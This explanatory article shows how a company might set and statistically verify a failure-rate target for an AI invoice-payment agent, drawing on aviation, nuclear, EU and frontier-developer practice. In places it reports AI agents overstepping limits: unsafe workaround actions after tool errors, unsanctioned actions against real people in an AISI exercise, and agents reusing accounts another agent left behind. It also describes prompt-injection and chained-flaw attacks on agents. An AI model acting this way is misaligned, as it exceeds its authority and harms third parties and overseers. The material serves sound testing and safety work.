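The company may also need to keep improving the agent after it meets the target. Many industries use two risk limits. Risk above the higher limit is unacceptable. Between the two, a company must keep reducing risk until the cost of doing so is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This principle is called ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). For the invoice agent, 1 in 10,000 could be the higher limit. If a cheap check would cut the rate to 1 in 30,000, the company should add it even though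 the agent already meets the target.

### A separate target for attacks

Suppose 20 of the month's invoices are malicious and 1% of these attacks succeed. That gives an expected 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 successful attacks a month, or about one every five months. At $2,000 each, they cost $400 a month on average, on top of the $4,000 for ordinary mistakes.

If the company combined attacks and mistakes in a single failure rate, it could easily miss a serious weakness. Only 1 invoice in 1,000 is malicious, so about three-quarters of random samples of 300 invoices would contain none. An agent that paid every malicious invoice could pass the test and then lose $40,000 a month to fraudsters.

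Ordinary tasks need separate tests, since red-teaming doesn't measure how often an agent fails when nobody is attacking it. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agents in working software environments, includes a set of "intrinsic failure" tasks. Each combines a harmless request with circumstances that make the obvious shortcut unsafe, such as conflicting records or a deletion whose proper scope is unclear. To pass, the agent has to notice the ambiguity and narrow the action, ask for clarification or refuse the destructive option.

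*RATION* (2026), which proposes a system for controlling what agents may access, includes a small experiment of this kind. The researchers gave an agent built on GPT-5.4 ordinary tasks that required a service, and made that service return an error. When the error was a 404, which normally means a page is missing, the agent took unsafe actions in 83.3% of runs. When the service refused requests because it had received too many, the rate was 11.1%. Some agents explored the web or the local machine for another way to finish the task. The proposed system reduced both rates to zero. But the experiment used only 12 tasks for one error and 18 for the other, far too few to support a target like 1 in 10,000.

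An attack success rate is also less stable than an error rate, because attackers choose what to send and how often. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance, someone who sends 100 different forgeries has a 63% chance of getting at least one payment. If more attackers learn of the weakness and attacks rise from 20 a month to 200, the expected loss rises from $400 to $4,000. Attackers also tend to ask for as much as they can get. If they all asked for the $5,000 limit, the 0.2 successes expected from the original 20 attacks would cost $1,000 a month.

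A target of "1% attack success" therefore means little without a description of the attacks. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, recommends tying safety metrics to specific threats, such as prompt injection or an agent gaining permissions it should not have. The invoice company could set a target for attacks by an outsider who can send any email or attachment but can't edit the supplier record. It would need another target for attacks by a dishonest employee who can edit the record.

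### What an average hides

Even if the agent fails at exactly the accepted rate, the company's monthly losses will vary around an average of $4,000. If failures are independent and average two a month, about a third of months will have three or more, and the company should budget for those months.

Failures that are not independent are a much larger problem. The agent handles about 1,000 invoices per working day. Suppose a faulty update makes it send a whole day's payments, at $2,000 each, to the wrong accounts. The loss is $2 million. If this happens once in 500 months, the average loss is $4,000 a month, the same as from two scattered mistakes every month. A large company might not care whether its agent made scattered mistakes or failed all at once, but one day of misdirected payments would bankrupt a company with $1 million in the bank.

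A tail limit deals with this by capping the chance of a very large loss. The company might require that the chance of losing more than $100,000 in any month stays below 1 in 1,000. An agent with two scattered mistakes a month passes easily, because it would need more than 50 mistakes in one month to lose that much. The agent with the one disastrous day fails, because its chance of such a loss is 1 in 500.

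Safety regulators have long set limits of this sort. Many have one threshold for events that kill a single person and others for events that kill several, according to Koessler and colleagues. NRC (1998), a paper from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), points out that the NRC's goals are annual averages, but the risk can be substantially higher for short periods during some temporary plant configurations. The paper suggests that these periods might need their own numerical goal. For an agent, the equivalent period is probably the first few days after a model update.

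No company can run an agent for thousands of months to check a tail limit, so it has to rely mostly on design to meet the limit. A daily cap on total payments helps little. If the average invoice is about $2,000, ordinary payments total around $2 million a day, and any cap that allows them would also allow the disaster. A cap on payments to accounts the company has never paid could be much lower. With a cap of $50,000 a day across all such accounts, the company would have to miss the problem for more than two days before it lost $100,000.

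### Whether other industries' numbers transfer

Companies sometimes look to aviation or nuclear power for an established idea of "safe enough". Both industries have published numbers, but the units differ.

| Field | Limit | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | 1 in 1 billion | Per flight hour, for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing |
| IEC 61508, strictest level | Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 | Per demand, for a safety function needed at most once a year |
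| IEC 61508, strictest level | Between 1 in 1 billion and 1 in 100 million | Per hour, for a safety function needed more often |
| UK nuclear | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000; broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million | Per plant-year, for the death of a member of the public |
| Invoice agent | 1 in 10,000 | Per invoice, for wrong-party payments |

Koessler and colleagues quote the aviation and UK nuclear figures from regulators. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as a device that shuts down an overheating chemical reactor. The strictest of its four safety integrity levels (SILs) is SIL 4.

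According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the one-in-a-billion figure comes from an overall objective of fewer than one accident in 10 million flight hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion flight hours. The invoice company can divide its own total among several failures in the same way, but one in a billion would be absurdly strict for a $2,000 loss. At 20,000 invoices a month, it would allow one wrong payment in more than 4,000 years.

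The IEC level that a failure rate meets depends on the unit. The invoice agent acts 20,000 times a month, so the standard's hourly scale is the appropriate one. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the agent fails twice a month, or about 0.003 times an hour, which is more than 250 times the limit for SIL 1, the least strict level. Measured per demand, the same rate is at the strict end of SIL 3, but a supplier that advertised "SIL 3 reliability" for this agent would be using the wrong scale. The software block that stops payments to unknown accounts is closer to what the standard covers, since it is a separate safety function that acts when something else has gone wrong.

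Aircraft designers plan for parts to fail rather than relying on making each one nearly perfect. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) tells them to assume that single failures will happen, and that further failures will follow on the same flight unless the combination is extremely improbable. It adds that a design usually needs at least two safeguards.

Suppose the invoice company adds a second model to check each payment, and each model misses 1 in 100 of the malicious invoices. If their errors are independent, both will miss only 1 in 10,000. But if the models are similar, they will often miss the same forgeries, and the combined rate could stay close to 1 in 100. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that safety tests should examine the agent and the person working with it as a pair, because the reduction in risk depends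 mainly on whether their errors are uncorrelated. By this argument, even an imperfect agent can add safety by catching what a tired inspector misses. Before multiplying two failure rates, a company should measure how often both checks fail on the same case.

Nuclear safety goals are a more useful precedent. The NRC's goal is that an average person near a plant should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident no greater than 0.1% of that person's risk of death from all other accidents. A second goal applies the same percentage to cancer deaths. Both goals are relative to risks that people already bear, and the invoice company can likewise compare its agent with its staff.

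The NRC also uses a figure that is easier to estimate than deaths, the frequency of accidents that damage the reactor core. NRC (2000), a record of the commissioners' votes, mentions that an advisory committee wanted to make a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year a fundamental goal. Core damage can lead to deaths, roughly as payments to the wrong party can lead to financial loss. Any match between the nuclear figure and a target for agents is a coincidence, since the two are measured in different units.

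There is no single level of acceptable risk to copy from other industries. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the accepted frequency of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country.

### What the EU Code requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is a voluntary way for model developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most advanced models. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the chapter's obligations, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

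Measure 4.1 requires a signatory to define measurable risk tiers for each systemic risk it identifies. The tiers must be based on model capabilities but can also include risk estimates, and at least one tier must lie beyond what the model has reached. The signatory must also justify why its use of the tiers keeps risk acceptable, and it may proceed with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

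The Code lets each signatory decide what level of risk is acceptable. It requires estimates of the probability and severity of harm, but signatories can give these in words such as "moderate", so a developer could comply without stating what probability of harm it accepts. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, still sees value in the requirement, because a developer that has set its criteria in advance can't adjust its tolerance just before a release.

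Signatories must also add a safety margin to allow for later improvements in the model, tests that failed to bring out its full abilities, and safeguards that someone might get around. The invoice company also has reason to add a margin, since its test invoices may be easier than real ones. It could require a lower rate in testing than the 1 in 10,000 it can tolerate in use.

The safety chapter applies to models, not to systems built on them, so it sets no target for the invoice agent. But one of its reporting rules would suit any agent. When a signatory explains to the EU's AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable, it must also give the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. For the invoice agent, these would include a higher payment limit or a large rise in the number of invoices.

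### What the frontier developers commit to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) assesses the safety frameworks of 12 AI developers. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, used 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. They scored each criterion from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment. Phrases like "we may consider" scored lower than firm promises. One researcher first scored three of the areas and another scored governance, then two more reviewed all the scores.

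Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere was last at 8%, and the median was 18%. A developer that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 51%.

No developer in the study expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but didn't give the probability it would accept. xAI gave a threshold of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse. None set a measurable limit for its safeguards against misuse. The study's example of such a limit is that fewer than 1% of attempts to bypass the safeguards succeed, which is the same form of target as the 1% limit for malicious invoices.

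Stelling and colleagues based the overall percentages only on what the frameworks promise, so a developer with strict internal practices and a vague document would score badly. They didn't judge whether thresholds were set at a sensible level. Their criteria come from an earlier SaferAI proposal based on much older industries, and they call it an aspirational benchmark. The paper discloses that SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. The study covers Anthropic's policy of May 2025, not the version that replaced it in February 2026. The lack of numerical limits is a firmer finding than the ranking, because anyone can check it by reading the documents.

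### Failure rates proposed for agents

Very few publications propose an explicit failure rate for agents. The clearest recent example is *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that configure computer networks. It proposes a standard of about a 1 in 100,000 probability that an agent damages an existing service, and reports that no current system comes near this. It also distinguishes clean success from "dangerous success", where the new service works but something else breaks. A payment agent needs the same distinction, because it can pay the right supplier and still damage the ledger.

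The benchmark's figure comes from the "five nines" of telecommunications, which usually means that a service is available 99.999% of the time, or down for about five minutes a year. The benchmark instead applies the figure to the probability of damage across runs. At that rate, an agent that makes 10 network changes a day would cause damage about once every 27 years, while one that makes 10,000 a day would do so about every 10 days. The figure is a reasonable aspiration for network agents, but it isn't derived from the cost of an outage.

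Other recent papers provide parts of a target but not the limit itself. *AI Agent Systems* includes a formula for the rate of policy violations but no acceptable value. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates the severity of different failures but describes the ratings as illustrative and not validated. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) assigns probabilities to the layers of safeguards around a care robot, including a 90% chance that one of them holds. These probabilities are meant to show how the paper's calculations work, not to certify a robot. The 95% pass mark from Tuan and Sanyal is also illustrative. For now, a company has to derive its own rate.

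### The objection of false precision

Someone could object that "1 in 10,000" looks scientific but is based on guesses. The company assumed a loss of $2,000 per failure and chose $4,000 because it seemed affordable. Readers may also question a precise figure less than they would question "we think this agent is fairly safe". People also have a reason to produce a favourable number when a release depends on it.

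These are real weaknesses, but a company that leaves out the number still has a threshold. If it releases an agent that sends 1 payment in 2,000 to the wrong party, it has accepted $20,000 a month in losses, whether or not anyone did the calculation. If the company states a target, the finance department can object that $2,000 is too low an estimate, which it couldn't do if the company only called the agent "fairly safe".

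The NRC had a similar purpose. It expected a defined level of "safe enough" to improve public understanding and confidence, according to *Implementation of the Safety Goals*, a memorandum from its secretary (Chilk, 1990). The NRC did not make the goals a regulation, but they influenced its decisions. Aviation is similarly cautious with its figures. Sassofia (2024), a training firm, describes the probability ranges in European aviation guidance as "aids to engineering judgment". The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the current American guidance, has a section on justifying assumptions and data sources.

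The invoice company can do the same by recording who chose each input and why, and by reporting a range. If a wrong payment costs between $2,000 and $5,000, the accepted rate is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 25,000. An agent that meets only the 1 in 10,000 rate needs further review before release. People who want to launch the agent should not estimate the losses.

Published numbers also let outsiders see when a company relaxes its standards. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities. The final framework, published in August, did not include the draft's thresholds.

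## Working out how many test runs the target needs

To show that the invoice agent meets its target of 1 wrong-party payment in 10,000 invoices, the company needs about 30,000 test runs with no such payment. This figure holds only if the runs are independent and resemble real work.

### The zero-failure rule

Let p be the probability that the agent fails on any one invoice. It then has a probability of 1 − p of handling one invoice without a failure and, if the runs are independent, a probability of (1 − p)^n of handling n invoices without one. The company wants to make it unlikely that a bad agent passes by luck. If it accepts a 5% chance of this, it needs the n that satisfies:

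(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p). Since ln(0.05) is close to −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the answer is roughly:

n = 3 ÷ p

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also means that after n runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3 ÷ n. The table gives the number of runs needed at 95% confidence when zero, one or two failures are allowed.

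| Failure rate to rule out | No failures allowed | One failure allowed | Two failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 29,956 | about 47,440 | about 62,960 |

The 95% confidence level means that an agent that fails on exactly 1 invoice in 10,000 would pass the 29,956-run test 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that an agent that passed has a 95% chance of meeting the target, because that chance also depends on how good the agent was likely to be before the test. A company that wants 99% confidence needs about 46,000 runs without a failure.

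Many published safety tests are too small to support the claims people might base on them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this arithmetic to eight sets of harmful prompts that developers use to test models. A model that gave a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 1,000 would have a 73.1% chance of giving no harmful answers to the 313 prompts in StrongREJECT. Seven of the eight sets are large enough to rule out a rate of 1%, but none can rule out 0.1%, although the largest, with 2,100 prompts, comes close.

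### Allowing some failures

A zero-failure test is the shortest option, but it rejects many good agents. If the invoice agent's true failure rate were 1 in 20,000, half the target rate, it would still have a 78% chance of at least one failure in 29,956 runs. Even an agent with a tenth of the target failure rate would fail the test about a quarter of the time.

If the company allows one failure and runs 47,440 invoices, the agent that is ten times better passes 92% of the time. The extra 17,500 runs reduce the risk of rejecting a good agent without making the test stricter on bad ones. They may be worthwhile if a rejection means weeks of rework. Each further failure allowed adds slightly fewer runs. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control programs trained by trial and error, gives the number of runs needed to rule out a 5% failure rate at 90% confidence: 45 with no failures, 77 with one, 105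 with two and 132 with three.

The company must choose the number of allowed failures before testing starts. Suppose it plans 299 clean runs to rule out a 1% failure rate, sees one failure, and continues to 473 runs because the table allows one failure there. If it sees a second, it continues to 628, where the table allows two. Each line of the table is correct for a test planned at that length, but the company has given the agent several chances to pass. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 5.0% chance of passing the original test. With one extension, its chance rises to 7.6%, and with two it reaches 9.3%.

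Some results also justify neither release nor rejection. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for retesting agents after changes, passes an agent only if the whole confidence interval for its success rate lies above the required level. It fails the agent if the whole interval lies below that level, and otherwise counts the result as inconclusive. With 2 failures in 30,000 runs, the company can't yet claim that the invoice agent meets the target. The observed failure rate of 1 in 15,000 is better than the target, but the upper bound of about 1 in 4,800 is worse.

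Repairing the agent after a failure restarts the count, because the earlier runs tested a different version. A fix for one supplier's invoices may break the handling of another's. A company that counts the 20,000 clean runs from before the repair but leaves out the failure overstates its evidence.

### Stopping early without cheating

A sequential test lets the company check the results after every run, because its rules take the repeated checking into account. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the method in the 1940s. The company has to choose two failure rates in advance, one it must reject and one it would accept. It also has to set the chance it will tolerate of accepting an agent that fails at the first rate, and of rejecting one that fails at the second.

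Suppose the invoice company must reject an agent that fails in 1 of 10,000 runs, would gladly accept one that fails in 1 of 100,000, and tolerates a 5% chance of getting either decision wrong. The test's running score starts at zero. Each clean run adds 0.00009, because clean runs are slightly more likely with the better agent. Each failure subtracts 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, because a failure is ten times more likely with the worse one. The company accepts the agent if the score reaches +3 and rejects it if the score reaches −3.

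An agent with no failures passes after about 33,300 runs, slightly more than the fixed test requires. One failure adds about 25,600 runs. An agent that fails twice within about the first 18,000 runs is rejected. This test therefore saves runs almost entirely by rejecting bad agents early. An agent that fails once in 1,000 invoices would typically be rejected after about 2,000 runs, and the company could start fixing it.

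*agent-risk* (2026) applies a sequential test to changes in AI agents, such as a new version. For its test on live use, the company chooses an error level beforehand. If every run has at least the prohibited probability of harm, the chance of approving the change stays below that level. A company without such a rule that stops testing when the results look good has no comparable guarantee.

### Repeating the same scenario

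Running one invoice ten times is cheaper than writing ten invoices. It is also useful, because the model's output varies. But if the agent handles an invoice correctly once, it will probably do so again, so the second run provides less information than a new invoice would. The usual correction divides the number of runs by a "design effect":

effective runs = (m × k) ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of scenarios, k is the number of times each one runs, and ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same scenario. If ρ is 0, a repeat is as informative as a new scenario, and if ρ is 1, each scenario either always succeeds or always fails.

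With 300 scenarios, 10 runs of each and a correlation of 0.5, the company has 3,000 ÷ 5.5, or about 545 effective runs. If all 3,000 runs finish without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.55%, rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 independent runs would give. More repeats would hardly help, because 300 scenarios with this correlation can never give more than 600 effective runs. To meet the 1 in 10,000 target, the company would need at least 15,000 different invoices, however often it ran each one.

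The formula was designed for estimating averages, so it is only a rough guide when failures are very rare. If a test produces no failures, the company cannot estimate ρ from it. It could estimate ρ from a more common failure, such as neglected invoices, but this assumes that wrong-party payments cluster in the same way, and they may not. The cautious alternative is to count each scenario once.

Different scenarios can also be too similar. If a language model writes 15,000 invoices from the same template, they may all lack the layout that confuses the agent. *Best Practice*, a guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of government bodies), recommends diverse test items so that a quirk shared by many of them doesn't distort the result. The guide covers automated tests of models and mostly leaves agents to other documents, but this advice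 applies equally to invoices for testing an agent.

### Unrealistic cases and unreliable graders

Suppose the agent pays the wrong party on 1 in 1,000 scanned invoices and almost never fails on digital ones. If 1% of the test invoices are scans, its failure rate in testing is 1 in 100,000, and it has a 74% chance of completing 29,956 runs without a failure. But if 20% of real invoices are scans, it will pay the wrong party four times a month, twice the accepted number.

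The obvious remedy is to draw a random sample from the company's past invoices. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that existing test cases often don't follow the proportions of real use. It proposes a more formal method, which is to model how often each operating condition occurs and draw test cases in those proportions. Both methods sample past work, so the result may no longer apply if the company signs up 500 new suppliers next month.

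The number of runs needed also depends on how well the checking program detects wrong payments. If it misses one in five, 29,956 apparently clean runs support only the claim that the rate of wrong payments is below about 1.25 in 10,000, and the company needs about 37,400 runs to meet its target. If the program can't detect a type of wrong payment at all, no number of runs will reveal it. The company can easily check the program by planting known errors in the payment log and counting how many it finds.

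### When an attacker can try again

If each attack succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 1% and n at 100, this gives the 63% mentioned earlier. To keep the chance below 5% over 100 attempts, the company needs a rate of about 1 in 1,950 per attempt, and demonstrating that would take about 5,840 attack attempts with no successes. For 1,000 attempts, the company needs a rate of about 1 in 19,500, which would take about 58,400 attempts with no successes to demonstrate.

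Real attackers can do better or worse than the formula predicts. If the agent reliably rejects a particular forgery, sending it 100 times gains nothing. But an attacker who learns from each rejection may have a better chance on the hundredth attempt than on the first, in which case a test based on unchanging attacks underestimates the risk. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) studies the related problem of bounding the chance that an agent completes a dangerous task within a given number of attempts. It warns that its certificates hold only under assumptions about how the attempts behave and whether test results carry over to real use. Changing these assumptions can substantially change the number of attempts a certificate covers.

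### Reading a published result: 10 runs in 122

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs (8.2%). If the runs were independent and each had the same probability of such action, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 4% to 15%.

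They had different probabilities. One of the 10 runs involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other nine involved Anthropic's Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models combined | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

The overall 8.2% therefore depends heavily on how many runs AISI gave each model. If AISI had used Mythos 5 for every run, the rate might have been closer to 21%.

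The runs also weren't independent. One agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. Most of the unsanctioned actions came from a single sustained line of activity. The true uncertainty is therefore greater than these intervals show, and the design-effect formula can't easily correct them because nobody knows how strongly earlier runs influenced later ones.

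Even a perfect interval would not estimate the rate for a deployed product. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' maximum capabilities. The task was very hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task without leaving the intended scope. AISI states that the models are not commercially available in these configurations, and that it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The report shows that such behaviour is possible, so a deployer should test for it with its own tools and permissions rather than use the 8% figure in a risk assessment for, say, an invoice agent.

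### Why testing alone cannot show very low rates

For the invoice company, 30,000 runs are inconvenient but feasible. The targets used in aviation are too strict to verify this way. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a permitted failure probability of 1 in 1 billion for a 10-hour mission. Testers running one copy would wait, on average, more than 1.1 million years to see a single failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years.

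The two NASA researchers also examined ways to avoid such long testing. A developer could fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. Using data from an earlier experiment, they estimated that finding the last bug that had to be fixed in one program would take about 340,000 years. Separate teams could also write several versions of a program and have the system use the majority result. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs and their failures are independent, the system fails only about 3 times in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions and a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than independence predicts. Showing that joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as the original problem.

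Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that testers can run much faster than in real use. An invoice agent fits this exception because the company can test many copies in parallel. However, Butler and Finelli add that checking whether each answer is correct often takes longer than producing it.

The exception doesn't help with the company's tail limit on monthly losses. The limit allows a 1 in 1,000 chance of an excessive loss in any month, so demonstrating it by testing would take 2,995 months without such a loss, or about 250 years. Simulating 60 million invoices would cover the same volume, but only with one fixed version of the agent, and the company fears a loss from a faulty update that this version doesn't contain.

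Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion about safety-critical software in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They argued that testing, redundancy, good engineering practice and other kinds of evidence can each support only limited claims. Combining them supports stronger claims, but these would still fall several orders of magnitude short of what some real systems require. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for its strictest safety level but also acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

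Other writers later credited the pair with a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. In *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* (2011), they replied that they had never proposed one, because the limit depends on the system, the evidence and how much testing someone can pay for. Faster computers have since made very long simulated tests affordable, but they think this shifts the doubt to other questions, such as whether the test environment and the grader are trustworthy. They also disagree that regulators should settle for good practice without numbers, because there is little hard evidence of how much those practices improve reliability.

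The best-known example is driving. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as their baseline. By the rule of three, autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are no worse, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night. Showing that they are 20% safer, with an 80% chance that the test detects the difference, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Injuries are more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no worse.

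The second calculation matters to a company that wants to advertise its agent as better than its staff, because showing this takes far more invoices than showing that the agent meets a fixed target. Suppose staff lose $3,000 a month to wrong-party payments, or 1.5 such payments in 20,000 invoices. By the RAND formula, showing that the agent's rate is 20% lower would take about 1.65 million invoices, nearly seven years of the company's work.

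The driving figures are also optimistic in one respect. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, Koopman (2025) points out that every software update, perhaps weekly, potentially invalidates the experience gathered before it. A change in the operating environment can do the same. An agent whose model supplier updates it every few months has the same problem. If a test takes longer than the interval between updates, the next update may invalidate its results before it finishes.

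### What to do when testing falls short

The most effective response is to reduce the damage a failure can do. If the company holds each payment for a day and the accounts department recovers 90% of the misdirected money in that time, the average loss falls from $2,000 to $200. The acceptable failure rate then rises to 1 in 1,000, and 2,995 clean runs are enough. The company also has to test the hold, since it now depends on it, but checking that software delays every payment is much easier than showing that a language model almost never makes a certain mistake.

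Simulating rare cases can reduce the number of test runs even further. Suppose 1% of invoices come from a supplier whose name closely resembles another's, and a software check blocks wrong-party payments on all the others. The agent can then fail on 1 in 100 of the confusable invoices and still meet the overall target of 1 in 10,000. The company can generate and test 299 different confusable invoices instead of waiting for them to turn up among 30,000 ordinary ones. If the software check doesn't block every wrong-party payment among the other 99%, the company has to run the full 30,000-invoice test on those as well.

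Combining evidence in this way requires judgement about how far to trust each part. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that claims about dependability are rarely certain and that expert judgement will continue to play a part. They want people to state their confidence in a claim formally. The remaining doubt can matter a good deal. If the company's engineer is 95% sure that the rate is 1 in 10,000 and thinks it could otherwise be 1 in 1,000, the expected rate is 1.45 in 10,000. That raises the expected loss to $5,800 a month, above the $4,000 limit, even though the engineer is probably right that the agent meets its target.

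## Testing the agent, and keeping the tests contained

Thirty thousand runs without a recorded failure are weak evidence that an agent is safe if the test mailbox holds only tidy invoices, or if the grading program misses half the mistakes. A badly contained test can also cause damage. During 2026, agents under evaluation at several organisations reached real websites, accounts and people.

The invoice company starts by building a copy of the agent's working environment. It runs ordinary invoices through the copy, breaks some of the tools, sends malicious invoices, and checks whether the agent oversteps its limits when nobody is attacking it. Then it grades the runs and checks the grader. Some of the advice below comes from the July 2026 guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network plans to focus particularly on agents in its next guidance,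 according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### Building a copy of the workplace

Huo and colleagues advise companies to run an agent through complete workflows in a staging environment as close to the live one as possible. The invoice agent needs a mailbox, purchase orders, supplier records, a ledger, and a simulated bank that accepts payment requests without moving money.

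The most common problem is an unnoticed difference between the copy and the real system. If the live login can edit supplier records and the test login can't, no test will show the agent changing a supplier's bank details. The company can find such differences by comparing the two sets of permissions line by line. It can also have the agent process a few hundred past invoices in the copy, using ones whose correct outcome the accounts department knows. If the agent fails on invoices that staff paid without difficulty, someone should inspect the copy before concluding that the agent is at fault.

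A few hundred runs also show whether the logs record everything. The network's guide recommends small trial runs like these before a full test, since a wrong setting could otherwise spoil all 30,000 runs. It warns against adjusting an agent's prompts on the same cases that produce the final result. It suggests 70–80% of the cases for adjustments and the rest for the final count as a starting point, but says the absolute numbers matter more than the percentages. The invoice company needs nearly all its cases for the final count, so it should adjust the prompts on a few hundred separate invoices.

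### Ordinary invoices and broken tools

Testing starts with ordinary invoices because the target of 1 in 10,000 applies to them. Typical failures are paying an invoice twice or paying the wrong supplier because its name is similar. These failures appear in the simulated bank's records, regardless of what the agent reports in its closing message.

Next, the company makes tools fail on purpose. Few agent developers seem to do this. Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only about 7–8% of tests covered security, performance, resilience or similar properties, and most of those were about security. Agent frameworks rarely offer a way to inject faults, so the company may have to build the faults into its simulated tools.

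| Fault | Safe response | How a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| The purchase-order search returns nothing | Leave the invoice unpaid and pass it to a person | A payment with no matching order |
| The bank takes a payment, but the confirmation never arrives | Look up the payment before trying again | Two payments for one invoice |
| The supplier record loads without an account number | Pass the invoice to a person | A payment to the account number printed on the invoice |
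| The approver's mailbox sends an automatic reply | Keep waiting | A payment above $5,000 with no recorded approval |

An agent can also fail by doing too little. If one supplier record won't load and the agent abandons the whole day's batch, it makes no wrong payments, but about 1,000 suppliers have to wait for their money.

### Malicious invoices

To test for prompt injection, the red team puts hostile instructions into invoices and emails and counts how often the agent acts on them. A wrong payment is the obvious sign of failure, but the agent has also started to follow the instructions if it searches for the attacker's account number or emails a colleague asking them to update it, even if no money moves.

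Published figures are a poor substitute for this test. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get forbidden help from the model. Prompt injection is a different attack, so the remaining 8.5% doesn't measure how often an agent built on Astra would obey a forged invoice. The large difference between the two models still suggests that a company should repeat its attack tests whenever its supplier changes the model.

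OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes an older test of a complete agent product, in which CAISI, a US government testing body, attacked ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. CAISI found two security flaws and at first thought that the product's other protections made them useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a form of prompt injection, and the attack worked about half the time. That rate is for a single attack built by experts, so a company can't use it to estimate what share of all attacks would work, and the test is now more than a year old. But it does show why a red team needs the assembled agent, since attackers may be able to combine flaws that look harmless alone.

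Neither figure is a 2026 prompt-injection rate for an enterprise agent, so the invoice company has to measure its own rate, using its own tools and permissions, and compare it with its 1% target.

### Overstepping without an attacker

An agent can exceed its authority even if nobody has tampered with its inputs. AISI tested this in September 2026, in a setting very different from an accounts department. For *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 100 scenarios. In each one, the agent faced a difficult hacking exercise against named targets, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to be on. A second model simulated the results of every tool call, so the agent couldn't reach anything real. The researchers ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns, with OpenAI's filters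 against cyber misuse switched off.

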